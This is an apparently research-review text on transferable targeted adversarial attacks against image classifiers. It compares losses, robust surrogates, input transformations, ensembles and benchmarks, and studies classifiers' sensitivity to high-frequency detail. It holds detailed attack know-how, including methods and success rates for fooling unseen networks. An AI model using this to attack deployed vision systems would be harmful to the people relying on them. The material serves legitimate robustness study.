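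To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a random target label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier return that label. They then relabelled each picture with its target and trained a new classifier on these pictures. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person, but the classifier still did well on ordinary test photographs with their correct labels. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class.

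Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features. This explains why untargeted attacks transfer, but makes it harder to understand why targeted ones transfer less. If a perturbation adds patterns of the target class, and the victim model has learned the same patterns, it should give the target label. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features.

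The account can still hold if models share only some of their non-robust features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an extreme case, in which two models learn from separate parts of the input. Both can be easy to fool, but a perturbation made for one has no effect on the other. An untargeted attack can transfer even when the overlap is small, because damaging a few features may be enough to stop the victim from predicting the true label. A targeted attack probably has to change more of the features that the victim uses to make it predict the target label.

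### Surrogates with a little robustness

If fragile, unshared features are the problem, a surrogate that relies on them less should produce images that transfer better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with ResNet-50 surrogates that had gone through adversarial training. This kind of training looks for the worst small perturbation of each training picture and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on it:

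$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} J_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $r$ limits the overall length of the perturbation, and a larger $r$ gives a more robust network. Springer and colleagues used surrogates with $r$ equal to 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 is ordinary training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such training, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over the picture changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

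They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with random targets, 300 steps and the usual budget of 16. The attack used momentum, random changes to the picture at each step, smoothed gradients and the loss from the Logit attack. The victim models below include CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions and classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text fits it best.

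| Victim | Targeted success, $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

At $r = 0.1$, the success rate rose on all ten victims for which Springer and colleagues give figures, and roughly quadrupled on ResNet-50 v2. The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of loss. Images made on the slightly robust surrogate with the older cross-entropy loss succeeded more often than images made on the ordinary surrogate with the better loss, again on all ten victims.

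Targeted attacks transfer less when the surrogate is too robust. For the convolutional victims, the best $r$ was about 0.1, and in most cases success fell well before $r = 1$. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary victims use, so the attack no longer changes those features.

They then tested more directly whether the networks share features. They altered 990 pictures so that the surrogate's second-to-last layer would respond to each as it did to one of ten other pictures, and again used a cosine to measure whether the victim's second-to-last layer did the same. For VGG-16, the cosine rose from 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.53 at $r = 0.1$, then fell back to 0.33 at $r = 5$. For ViT, it rose from 0.07 to 0.20, then fell to 0.09.

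The rise and fall match those in the targeted attacks, which supports the explanation. But the cosines can't be compared between victims. With an ordinary surrogate, CLIP has a cosine of 0.53 and a targeted success rate of 0.4%, while EfficientNet-B4 has a cosine of 0.09 and a success rate of 39.6%. Unrelated pictures may have a higher cosine in some networks than in others, and the paper gives no baseline.

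Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) provide further evidence in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, working mainly with CIFAR-10. For each test picture, they took a random other picture and altered it until it produced the same response as the test picture in a chosen network's second-to-last layer. The altered picture therefore contained the features that network used for the test picture, but little else that would reveal the test picture's label. They then ran the altered pictures through an independently trained, ordinary ResNet-50.

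The ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 58.3% of these pictures correctly when the chosen network was an ordinary one, 79.9% when it was slightly robust ($r = 1/16$) and 56.3% at $r = 1$. It therefore recognised the slightly robust network's features more readily than those of another ordinary network. A possible confound is that a robust network's features are harder to imitate, so the starting picture has to change more and may come to look more like the original. But that should raise accuracy most at high $r$, where accuracy fell.

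Overall similarity between networks predicts transfer less well. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared many convolutional networks with a score that measures how similarly their layers respond to the same set of pictures. The scores averaged 0.45 and ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. They helped to predict transfer for some attacks, but the results varied between subsets of the data. DenseNets were consistently among the least similar to other networks, yet in the table above attacks transfer most easily to DenseNet-121. Transfer may depend on whether two networks share the particular features that an attack changes, which an average over all layers can miss.

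The way a network is trained may also affect which features it shares with other networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features useful to networks trained with labels are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of pictures. It also reports that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained in these different ways. This could explain the 0.4% for CLIP, but not why targeted images so often fail to transfer between two ResNets trained on the same photographs and labels.

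### A competing account of slight robustness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the benefit of slightly robust surrogates through two properties, smoothness and gradient similarity, without appealing to features. A surrogate is smoother if its gradient changes less as the picture changes. They measure this by the largest curvature of the loss around the picture, which is lower for smoother surrogates. Gradient similarity is the same cosine that Liu and colleagues used.

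In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, more adversarial training made the surrogate steadily smoother but also made its gradients less similar to the victim's. Transfer was best at a low level of robustness, where the surrogate was already smoother and its gradients had lost little of their similarity. Zhang and colleagues think the similarity falls because adversarial training uses pictures unlike natural photographs. In support, they report that other ways of altering the training pictures, such as blending two of them, also reduced gradient similarity and made transfer worse.

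They could also improve transfer by making surrogates smoother without adversarial training, for example by penalising large gradients with respect to the image. This does not rule out the feature account, because a network with smaller gradients reacts less to small perturbations, so the penalty probably makes it slightly robust as well. Separating the two accounts would require surrogates that are equally smooth but rely on fragile features to different degrees.

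Zhang and colleagues state their theory for untargeted attacks and say that targeted ones follow a similar form. But in the second study by Springer and colleagues, slight robustness on CIFAR-10 improved targeted transfer greatly and untargeted transfer only a little. The feature account gives a reason for this difference, since a targeted attack needs more of the victim's features to respond. Smoothness alone doesn't explain it, although untargeted attacks may also have had less room to improve.

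### Does the perturbation contain the target?

The victim model may fail to predict the target label because the perturbed image contains few features of the target class. An iterative attack keeps whatever changes raise the surrogate's score for the target label, and its loss doesn't require those changes to resemble the target class. A perturbation fitted to one image and one network could therefore consist mostly of patterns specific to that network.

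The relabelling experiment counts against the strongest version of this idea. When Springer and colleagues repeated it in the same study, the new classifier reached 46.8% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs (chance is 10%) and 49.2% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes (chance is about 11%).

Some of that accuracy might come from faint traces of robust features, such as an actual outline of the target. To check this, Springer and colleagues replaced the random targets with a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog might become a "cat". A classifier that learns the visible shape of a dog from these images will call real dogs cats, so learning the original image's robust features lowers its accuracy. Accuracy still reached 21.9% and 38.3%, so the images must have contained non-robust features of the target.

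But a training set contains thousands of perturbations for each label, and a classifier can learn a pattern from them that is too faint to matter in any single picture. These datasets also have nine or ten labels, while the targeted transfer rates that need explaining are mostly for 1,000. There are at least three ways to test the idea further:

- **Train on the perturbed pictures with all 1,000 labels.** Do this separately for several attacks whose transfer rates are known. If missing target information is the cause, the attacks that transfer badly should produce classifiers that do little better than chance on ordinary photographs.
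- **Move the perturbation to other photographs.** Take the perturbation that turns a pug into a "sea lion" and add it to pictures of other things. If the sea lion score rises only for the pug, the perturbation fits one picture. If it rises for many pictures on the surrogate but for none on the victim, the perturbation fits one network.
- **Compare the victim's response with real examples.** Measure how close its second-to-last layer comes to its usual response to photographs of the target class, with the unaltered picture as a baseline.

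### Which explanations can be true together

The narrow goal, the geometry and the unshared features are compatible explanations, and they probably describe one cause at different levels. Two networks that learn different features will place a label's region differently, and a targeted attack fails if the image lands outside the target label's region on the second network.

Attacks on speech recognisers show that a very specific target is not enough to prevent transfer. Olivier and colleagues used whole sentences as targets and attacked recognisers pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. On six recognisers that the attack had not used, but that were trained on the same kind of recordings as the surrogates, 50% to 81% of the target words appeared correctly in the transcripts. On four recognisers without this pretraining, 6% to 8% did. Olivier and colleagues think pretraining makes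 recognisers learn more of the same features, but they didn't measure this.

The strong versions of the two explanations conflict. The unshared-features explanation says the perturbation contains patterns of the target class that the victim doesn't use, while the missing-information explanation says it contains hardly any patterns of that class. The CIFAR-10 results favour unshared features. Targeted images from an ordinary ResNet-50 largely failed to transfer, yet a new network trained on perturbed pictures made by the same general method learned to recognise real photographs. Milder versions of both explanations could be true, with the target's patterns present but weak, and the victim sensitive to only some of them.

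Part of the gap in older results comes from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient fades as the surrogate becomes confident, rather than from differences between networks. In the first study by Springer and colleagues, targeted attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded against VGG-16 9.6% of the time with cross-entropy and 40.0% of the time with a different loss.

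## How far does better optimisation of each image close the gap?

How much better optimisation helps depends heavily on the surrogate. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) made images on ResNet-50 using the plain cross-entropy loss, momentum and random changes to the picture at each step. DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 44.9% of them. Newer methods raise this to around 90%. But when the images are made on VGG-16 or Inception v3, even a strong combination of these methods averages only about 26% on other networks.

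All the attacks in this section optimise each image separately. Most change one part of the procedure, so their results also help show what was going wrong in earlier attacks.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

Let $z_t$ be the target label's logit and $p_t$ its probability. The cross-entropy loss for the target is

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, differentiate this with respect to $z_t$. The first term gives −1. The second gives $e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_t$, so

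$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

The gradient shrinks towards zero as the surrogate's probability for the target label approaches 1. The last column of the table below shows how much larger the target's logit must be than the other logit to reach each probability in a classifier with two labels.

| Target probability $p_t$ | Gradient $p_t - 1$ | Lead in logits (two labels) |
|---|---|---|
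| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.9 |

These attacks use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one. The usual momentum formula also divides each gradient by its size, but some attackers leave out the division, and weak gradients can then matter. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), for example, prints an algorithm that adds each gradient to the running total without dividing it. One early gradient of 0.5 then counts as much as 500 later gradients of 0.001, and the direction of the steps hardly changes any more. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, calls this kind of problem "noise curing".

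The direction of the gradient changes as well. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, derive it for the network's second-to-last layer. That layer's response $\phi$ determines each logit through a set of weights, $z_i = W_i^{T}\phi + b_i$. Rearranged, their formula is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = -(1-p_t)\Big[\,W_t - \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\, W_i\Big]$$

The factor $1-p_t$ only affects the size. The bracket gives the direction, which raises the target's logit and lowers those of its rivals in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.98, one rival has 0.015 and all the other labels share 0.005. That rival receives three quarters of the downward push. It is the surrogate's second most probable label, but it may not be the victim's, so the late steps probably change details that matter mainly to the surrogate.

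Weng and colleagues plotted the logits of 50 adversarial images made on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the target's lead over its closest rivals grew quickly and then levelled off, after which all their logits fell together.

### New losses and more steps

Li and colleagues tackled the fading gradient in 2020 with a loss known as Po+Trip. They scale the logits to a vector $u$ whose absolute values add up to one, and measure its distance from a vector $v$ that is almost 1 for the target and 0 for every other label:

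$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

This is the Poincaré distance, which grows without limit towards the edge of a ball of radius 1. The target vector lies almost on that edge, so the gradient grows as the logits approach the target. A second term, the triplet loss, pulls the logits towards the target label and away from the true one. It compares angles, so the logits' overall size has no effect, as *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains.

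Zhao and colleagues think Po+Trip makes the gradient grow too much, so the attack overshoots. Their Logit attack drops softmax and uses the loss $L = -z_t$, whose gradient with respect to the target logit is −1 at every step. They compared the three losses on the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest, with the usual budget of 16. The table shows targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
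|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

Earlier researchers typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, as is common for untargeted attacks. The results for the three losses differ by less than three points at 20 steps but by 30 points at 300, so a researcher who stopped early could easily conclude that the choice of loss hardly matters. Running 300 steps took only about three seconds per image on one graphics processor.

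Stopping the optimisation early can change which method does better. In one test, the attacker optimised each image on several networks similar to the victim. Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps, but cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4% after 100.

More steps alone are not enough. Liu and colleagues used 100 steps in 2016, and almost none of their targeted images transferred. When Zhao and colleagues added the usual aids one at a time, random resizing raised targeted transfer substantially, while momentum and smoothed gradients made little difference. The 44.9% for cross-entropy also comes from an attack with random resizing, so much of the progress since 2016 probably did not depend on a new loss.

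The choice of loss matters more when the surrogate is VGG-16. Images made on VGG-16 with cross-entropy had a success rate of at most 0.7% on any other network, however many steps the attack took. Images made with the Logit attack reached 11.2% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on DenseNet-121.

It also matters more for difficult targets. Zhao and colleagues ranked the labels by how likely they were for the original image and tried targets from the second place to the last. Cross-entropy fell from 89.9% to 25.1% and the Logit attack from 83.8% to 52.8%. Cross-entropy therefore looks like the better loss if the experimenter tests only the easiest target. (Weng and colleagues repeated the test and got almost the same figures for the Logit attack, but only 77.4% and 7.0% for cross-entropy.)

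### Testing the saturation explanation

Weng and colleagues tested saturation more directly by dividing every logit by a constant $T$ before softmax. The target then needs $T$ times the lead to reach the same probability, so a larger $T$ delays saturation and a value below 1 brings it forward. These are their results from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 steps:

| $T$ | 0.5 | 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Logit attack |
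|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 19.5% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

This is good evidence for the saturation explanation, because the attacks differ only in $T$ and the success rate changes as predicted at low $T$. At a very large $T$, the softmax probabilities are all close to 1/1,000, and the pushes against the different rivals nearly cancel out. Only the push towards the target remains, as in the Logit attack, and the results are nearly the same as that attack's. A moderate $T$ works best, so some pressure on the closest rivals seems to help.

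The best $T$ depends on the surrogate. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, $T = 5$ gives 6.9% and $T = 20$ gives 11.1%. To avoid choosing $T$, Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest ones. Once the target has the largest logit, its scaled logit exceeds the next largest by exactly 1, which keeps its probability below $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. This version reached 76.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but only 23.0% for the least likely target, compared with 52.4% for the Logit attack.

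A third version lowers the angle between $\phi$ and the target's weights $W_t$. It did best on the least likely target, with 66.3%, but almost never transferred from VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues don't know why. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, acknowledges that an attacker would have to choose a version for each new surrogate. It proposes a Gaussian-based rescaling instead and reports better results than the Logit attack.

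### Making the perturbation less specific

A loss that never saturates can still produce a perturbation that works only on the surrogate. Diverse inputs (DI) counters this by randomly resizing and padding the picture differently from step to step before computing the gradient, so patterns that work at only one size and position gain little over many steps. The translation-invariant method (TI) smooths the gradient with a small grid of weights. This approximates averaging the gradient over shifted copies of the picture, and it also acts as a low-pass filter.

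Object-based diverse input, a more elaborate version of DI, projects the picture onto the surface of a 3D object, as *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) describes. Weng and colleagues tested it with a package, a pillow and a book as the objects. With the Logit loss, 86.8% of the images they made on ResNet-50 transferred to DenseNet-121, compared with 93.3% when they divided the logits by the gap between the two largest logits.

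Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, tested whether a targeted perturbation works only on the photograph it was made for. They made perturbations on DenseNet-121, added each one to all the other photographs and counted how often DenseNet-121 gave the target label. Every perturbation made with DI, TI and momentum worked on more photographs than the matching one made with plain I-FGSM. The plain attack's perturbations are therefore more specific to their own photographs, and they are also known to transfer worse. But comparing only two methods doesn't prove that working on many photographs makes a perturbation transfer.

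Wei and colleagues then built an attack on the idea. At each step, they crop a random part of the original photograph, enlarge it to full size and add the same perturbation $\delta$ to both versions. The attack minimises

$$J(x+\delta,\,y^*) + J(x_{\text{crop}}+\delta,\,y^*) - \lambda \cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(x_{\text{crop}}+\delta)\big)$$

where $f_l$ is the response of a middle layer and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last term. The first two terms require the perturbation to produce the target on both pictures, and the third makes the network respond to them in similar ways. Wei and colleagues claim a 12% improvement over earlier attacks. They call the property self-universality, because the perturbation has to work on different parts of one photograph.

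Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a small perturbation can contain a strong pattern of the target. They ran the attack on a uniform grey picture and added the resulting perturbation to 1,000 photographs. With the Logit loss, VGG-16 gave the target label 65.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.8%, averaged over all 1,000 targets. With cross-entropy, the figures were 20.1% and 9.2%. Each perturbation was apparently tested only on the network it was made for, so the results are little evidence about transfer.

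Clean feature mixup, which Byun and colleagues introduced in 2023, randomly blends the surrogate's internal responses to the adversarial image with its responses to other, unaltered images while the attack runs. The target pattern must then be strong enough to survive this interference. The method needs a supply of other images but no extra training.

### Putting the target in many places

The Everywhere attack is based on the observation that two networks may rely on different parts of an image to recognise the same object. Zeng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a label, on an adversarial image made using VGG-16 with "marmoset" as the target label. VGG-16 relied on the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 relied on the lower right of the image, and the attack failed on ResNet-50.

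They therefore attack many parts of the image at once. At each step, they divide the image into a 4-by-4 grid, choose nine of the 16 blocks at random and make nine extra images, each showing one of these blocks surrounded by a plain average colour. They then adjust the image to make the surrogate classify all ten images, including the complete one, as the target.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the share of ResNet-50's highlighted area that was also highlighted for VGG-16 rose from 0.38 to 0.65. The same share for Inception v3 rose from 0.25 to 0.50. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the overlap would also rise if VGG-16's highlighted area got larger. The extra pictures may also help in the same way as random cropping.

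The table below gives the average targeted success on four victims after 200 steps. The victims are three convolutional networks and Swin, a vision transformer.

| Attack | Made on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Logit | 38.6% | 24.2% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-universality | 42.2% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Logit + Everywhere | 49.7% | 38.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
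| Clean feature mixup | 60.9% | 51.6% | 17.7% | 12.7% |
| Clean feature mixup + Everywhere | 69.8% | 61.4% | 26.1% | 26.8% |

Changing the surrogate from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 raises the Logit attack's success rate by 31 points. Keeping ResNet-50 and replacing the Logit attack with clean feature mixup plus Everywhere raises the success rate by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 make better surrogates because of their shortcut connections. Using a slightly robust surrogate raises the success rate further.

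The comparison isn't quite fair, because 200 steps of Everywhere take several times as much computation as 200 steps of the Logit attack. Everywhere computes gradients for ten pictures at each step instead of one.

### Ten more steps inside the network

Fine-tuning improves the image with less computation. The attacker first makes an ordinary targeted image, then adjusts it for a few more steps to change the response of one of the surrogate's middle layers. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng and colleagues compare three ways to do this, each with 160 ordinary steps followed by 10 fine-tuning steps. Images without fine-tuning get 200 ordinary steps.

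The oldest method, the intermediate level attack, pushes the layer's response further in the direction the first stage moved it. Feature-space fine-tuning instead measures how much each feature contributes to the target label and to the true label, then strengthens the features that support the target label and weakens those that support the true one. Zeng and colleagues noticed that these final steps tend to circle a region of good solutions, so they average the images from those steps, giving later ones more weight.

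From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, feature-space fine-tuning raised the success rate of the cross-entropy attack from 30.5% to 49.3%, or to 60.2% with averaging. The Logit attack rose from 61.9% to 64.1%, or to 69.3% with averaging. With averaging, ten steps in a middle layer therefore bring cross-entropy close to the Logit attack's original rate. Longer optimisation can't explain this, since the fine-tuned images get fewer steps in total. The result suggests that cross-entropy images are often close to ones that transfer.

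### Several surrogates at once

Optimising the image on several networks is a more direct way to avoid fitting it to one. Liu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016, averaging the networks' predicted probabilities, and it was the only method they tested that produced high targeted transfer rates. Dong and colleagues later combined the networks' logits or losses instead.

Zhao and colleagues found that the Logit attack succeeds much more often with extra surrogates. With ten target labels and ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, its success rate was 75.9% on DenseNet-121 and 72.5% on VGG-16. With four ResNets of different depths, the rates rose to 99.4% and 97.7%, although neither victim is a ResNet. With the budget halved to 8, the rates were 92.6% and 87.0% for four surrogates, compared with 44.5% and 46.8% for one.

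Using several surrogates doesn't always help this much. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic ensemble attack succeeds about 99% of the time on three of what appear to be its four surrogates, but less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers. The best ensemble method in the benchmark, SASD-WS, first retrains the surrogate so that its loss changes more gradually, and has an average success rate of 42.2% over all 13 models.

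### The methods under common settings

The same benchmark compares most of the single-surrogate attacks, using images made on ResNet-50. Its averages include ResNet-50 itself and the five defences, most of which withstand almost every targeted attack. The last column below is therefore an average over only the seven ordinary victims, calculated from the benchmark's individual results.

| Attack | All 13 models | Seven ordinary victims |
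|---|---|---|
| Self-universality | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Po+Trip | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| Logit | 14.8% | 14.6% |
| Clean feature mixup | 37.7% | 47.6% |
| Everywhere | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| L2T | 56.6% | 77.6% |

L2T, an untargeted design, does at least as well as Everywhere on all 13 models. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that attacks designed for targeted use generally do better than untargeted designs. Two other untargeted designs, BSR and DeCoWA, average 23.6% and 23.8%, ahead of three of the four targeted designs that also work by transforming the picture.

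They also conclude that changing a network's internal features consistently works better than changing its final logits. Clean feature mixup supports this, but feature-space fine-tuning scores below the Logit attack.

The older methods do far worse in this benchmark than in earlier tests. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the Logit attack reaches 22.8%, although three earlier papers report about 62%. Self-universality drops even further, from about 64% to 6.2%. The benchmark's smaller pictures, slightly smaller steps and perhaps newer ResNet weights may explain part of the drop. Wang and colleagues also build most attacks on momentum alone, so the Logit attack may have run without random resizing, which Zhao and colleagues had found essential. The benchmark's ranking may therefore partly reflect which attacks have changes to the picture built in.

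Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation an attack needs, but their results tables list only success rates. L2T's lead over Everywhere could therefore come partly from extra gradient computations.

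## Do classifiers rely on high-frequency content, and can it be exploited?

Ordinarily trained classifiers use fine detail that people barely notice, and an attacker can exploit this to cause errors. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made ten ImageNet networks mislabel an average of 89% of photographs by adding the fine detail of a drawn pattern of circles. There is much less evidence that an attacker can make a classifier give a chosen label by giving one photograph the fine detail of another. The LFAA paper tests this directly, but without the controls needed to interpret the result.

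### Photographs split in two

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 photographs using the Fourier transform. They put the lowest frequency at the centre of the table of waves $z$ and kept only the waves within a radius $r$ of it:

$$z_l(i,j) = \begin{cases} z(i,j) & \text{if the distance from } (i,j) \text{ to the centre is at most } r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

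The remaining waves form $z_h$, and transforming the two tables back gives a low-frequency and a high-frequency picture. With $r = 12$ on a 32-pixel photograph, the low-frequency picture keeps all waves that are at least 2.7 pixels long. To a person, it looks almost identical to the original, while the high-frequency picture shows hardly anything.

Wang, Wu and colleagues show eight test photographs for which a ResNet-18 labelled the original and its high-frequency part correctly but mislabelled the low-frequency part. This is direct evidence that a network can base its label on detail that people ignore. However, they selected these photographs for showing this pattern, so the examples don't measure how common it is.

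To check whether the network was simply responding to noise, Wang, Wu and colleagues split the photographs again with truncated singular value decomposition, a denoising method that separates an image's strongest patterns from its weakest. Far fewer photographs showed the effect, which suggests that the network was using more than random noise.

They also tried the split on a network that finds objects in larger photographs. Its mean average precision was 35.6% on the original photographs, 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. Yet in 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, it recognised some objects better without the high frequencies, so fine detail can also interfere with recognition.

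### What a network can learn from each part

Wang, Wu and colleagues then trained networks on only one part of each CIFAR-10 photograph and tested them on complete photographs. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Radius $r$ | Accuracy after training on the low part | After training on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

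Every network labelled at least 93% of its own training pictures correctly. But of the four trained on only the high frequencies, two did no better than chance on complete photographs, and the best reached only 20%. These results don't show that high frequencies contain little information, because the complete photographs also contained strong low frequencies that were absent from these networks' training pictures and may have drowned out the faint detail the networks had learned.

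Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same filter to the ImageNet pictures used for training and testing. Networks trained and tested on only high frequencies, in pictures that look nearly blank to a person, still labelled more than 50% of the test pictures correctly. Networks trained and tested on only the lowest frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, labelled more than 30% correctly. Fine detail therefore contains a lot of information about the label, even when there are 1,000 possible labels.

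A network can do without most high-frequency content. Yin and colleagues kept only the central 45-by-45 square of waves, which repeat every 10 pixels or more and make up about 4% of the total for a 224-pixel picture. A ResNet-50 still reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary one. An ordinary network seems to use finer detail because it helps a little, not because the network needs it to recognise objects.

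The order in which networks learn supports this. After one pass through the training data, the ResNet-18 of Wang, Wu and colleagues could label about 40% of the training pictures from their low-frequency content alone, at $r = 4$. A network trained on shuffled labels learned almost nothing from that content. Wang, Wu and colleagues think that networks learn broad patterns first because these lower the loss fastest, then use fine detail to lower it further. Two common training techniques, batch normalisation and blending training pictures, made their networks use high frequencies more.

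### Accuracy at the expense of robustness

From this, Wang, Wu and colleagues derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Let $x$ be a photograph and $x_l$ its low-frequency part. They assume that a person sees only the low frequencies, so $x$ and $x_l$ have the same correct label. They also assume that the classifier gives the two pictures different labels, as it did for the eight photographs. If the classifier is right about $x$, it must then be wrong about $x_l$. An attacker whose budget allows the change from $x$ to $x_l$ can therefore fool it simply by removing the high frequencies:

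$$f(x) = y, \quad f(x_l) \neq y, \quad d(x, x_l) < \epsilon$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two pictures. On such a photograph, the classifier can't be both accurate and robust.

The argument is valid, but it covers only photographs whose label changes when the high frequencies are removed, and only budgets large enough to remove them. In the five-pixel row from the first section, blurring lowers the bright pixel from 140 to 120, and this change of 20 already exceeds the usual budget of 16. It also does not follow that every accurate classifier is fragile, because the conflict does not arise for a classifier that gives $x$ and $x_l$ the same label.

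Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried to make a trained network less sensitive to high frequencies by mixing each weight in its first layer with its neighbours:

$$w_{i,j} \leftarrow w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k) \in N(i,j)} w_{h,k}$$

$N(i,j)$ is the set of eight neighbouring positions and $\rho$ controls the amount of smoothing. At $\rho = 1$, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of about 8 levels rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%. If reliance on high frequencies were the main cause of the network's vulnerability, smoothing should have helped more. But Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't retrain the network after smoothing it, so its other layers couldn't adapt.

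### How a Fourier heat map is made

Splitting a photograph reveals the combined effect of many frequencies. To measure them one at a time, Yin and colleagues made Fourier heat maps as follows:

1. Choose a single wave, with its own spacing and direction, and scale it so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. Call it $U_{i,j}$, where $(i,j)$ is its position in the Fourier table.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed strength $v$ and a random sign $s$, either 1 or −1, and add it to each colour channel of a test photograph $X$:
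$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + s\,v\,U_{i,j}$$
3. Repeat this for many photographs and record the share that the network mislabels.
4. Colour the point $(i,j)$ on the map according to that error rate, then start again with the next wave.

The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a strength of 4 and 1,000 photographs. For ImageNet, they used a strength of 15.7, a ResNet-50 and the entire validation set.

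For ordinarily trained networks, both maps show high error rates everywhere except in a small area at the centre. Adversarial training greatly reduces the errors further out. On ImageNet, a single wave of strength 15.7 can lower accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and some waves of strength 24 lower it to below 10%, although people can still see what the photograph shows. An attacker could therefore fool the network without knowing its weights.

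However, the ImageNet map shows only the central 63-by-63 square of the table. On a 224-pixel picture, the waves in that square repeat every 7 pixels or more, so the map is evidence of sensitivity to moderately fine stripes but doesn't cover the finest detail. Under Sharma and colleagues' 18.3% setting, described in the first section, nearly all of these waves would count as low-frequency.

The waves are also fairly strong. If the strength of 15.7 applies to each colour channel, as the formula suggests, most waves change some pixel values by about 25 levels, well above the usual budget of 16. Using the same strength for every wave may also favour the lowest frequencies in the comparison, because photographs already contain a lot of low-frequency content and an added wave changes it by a smaller proportion.

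Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure sensitivity without choosing a strength. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, average it over the colour channels and compute its Fourier transform $F$. They then calculate the share of the gradient's power in each ring around the centre:

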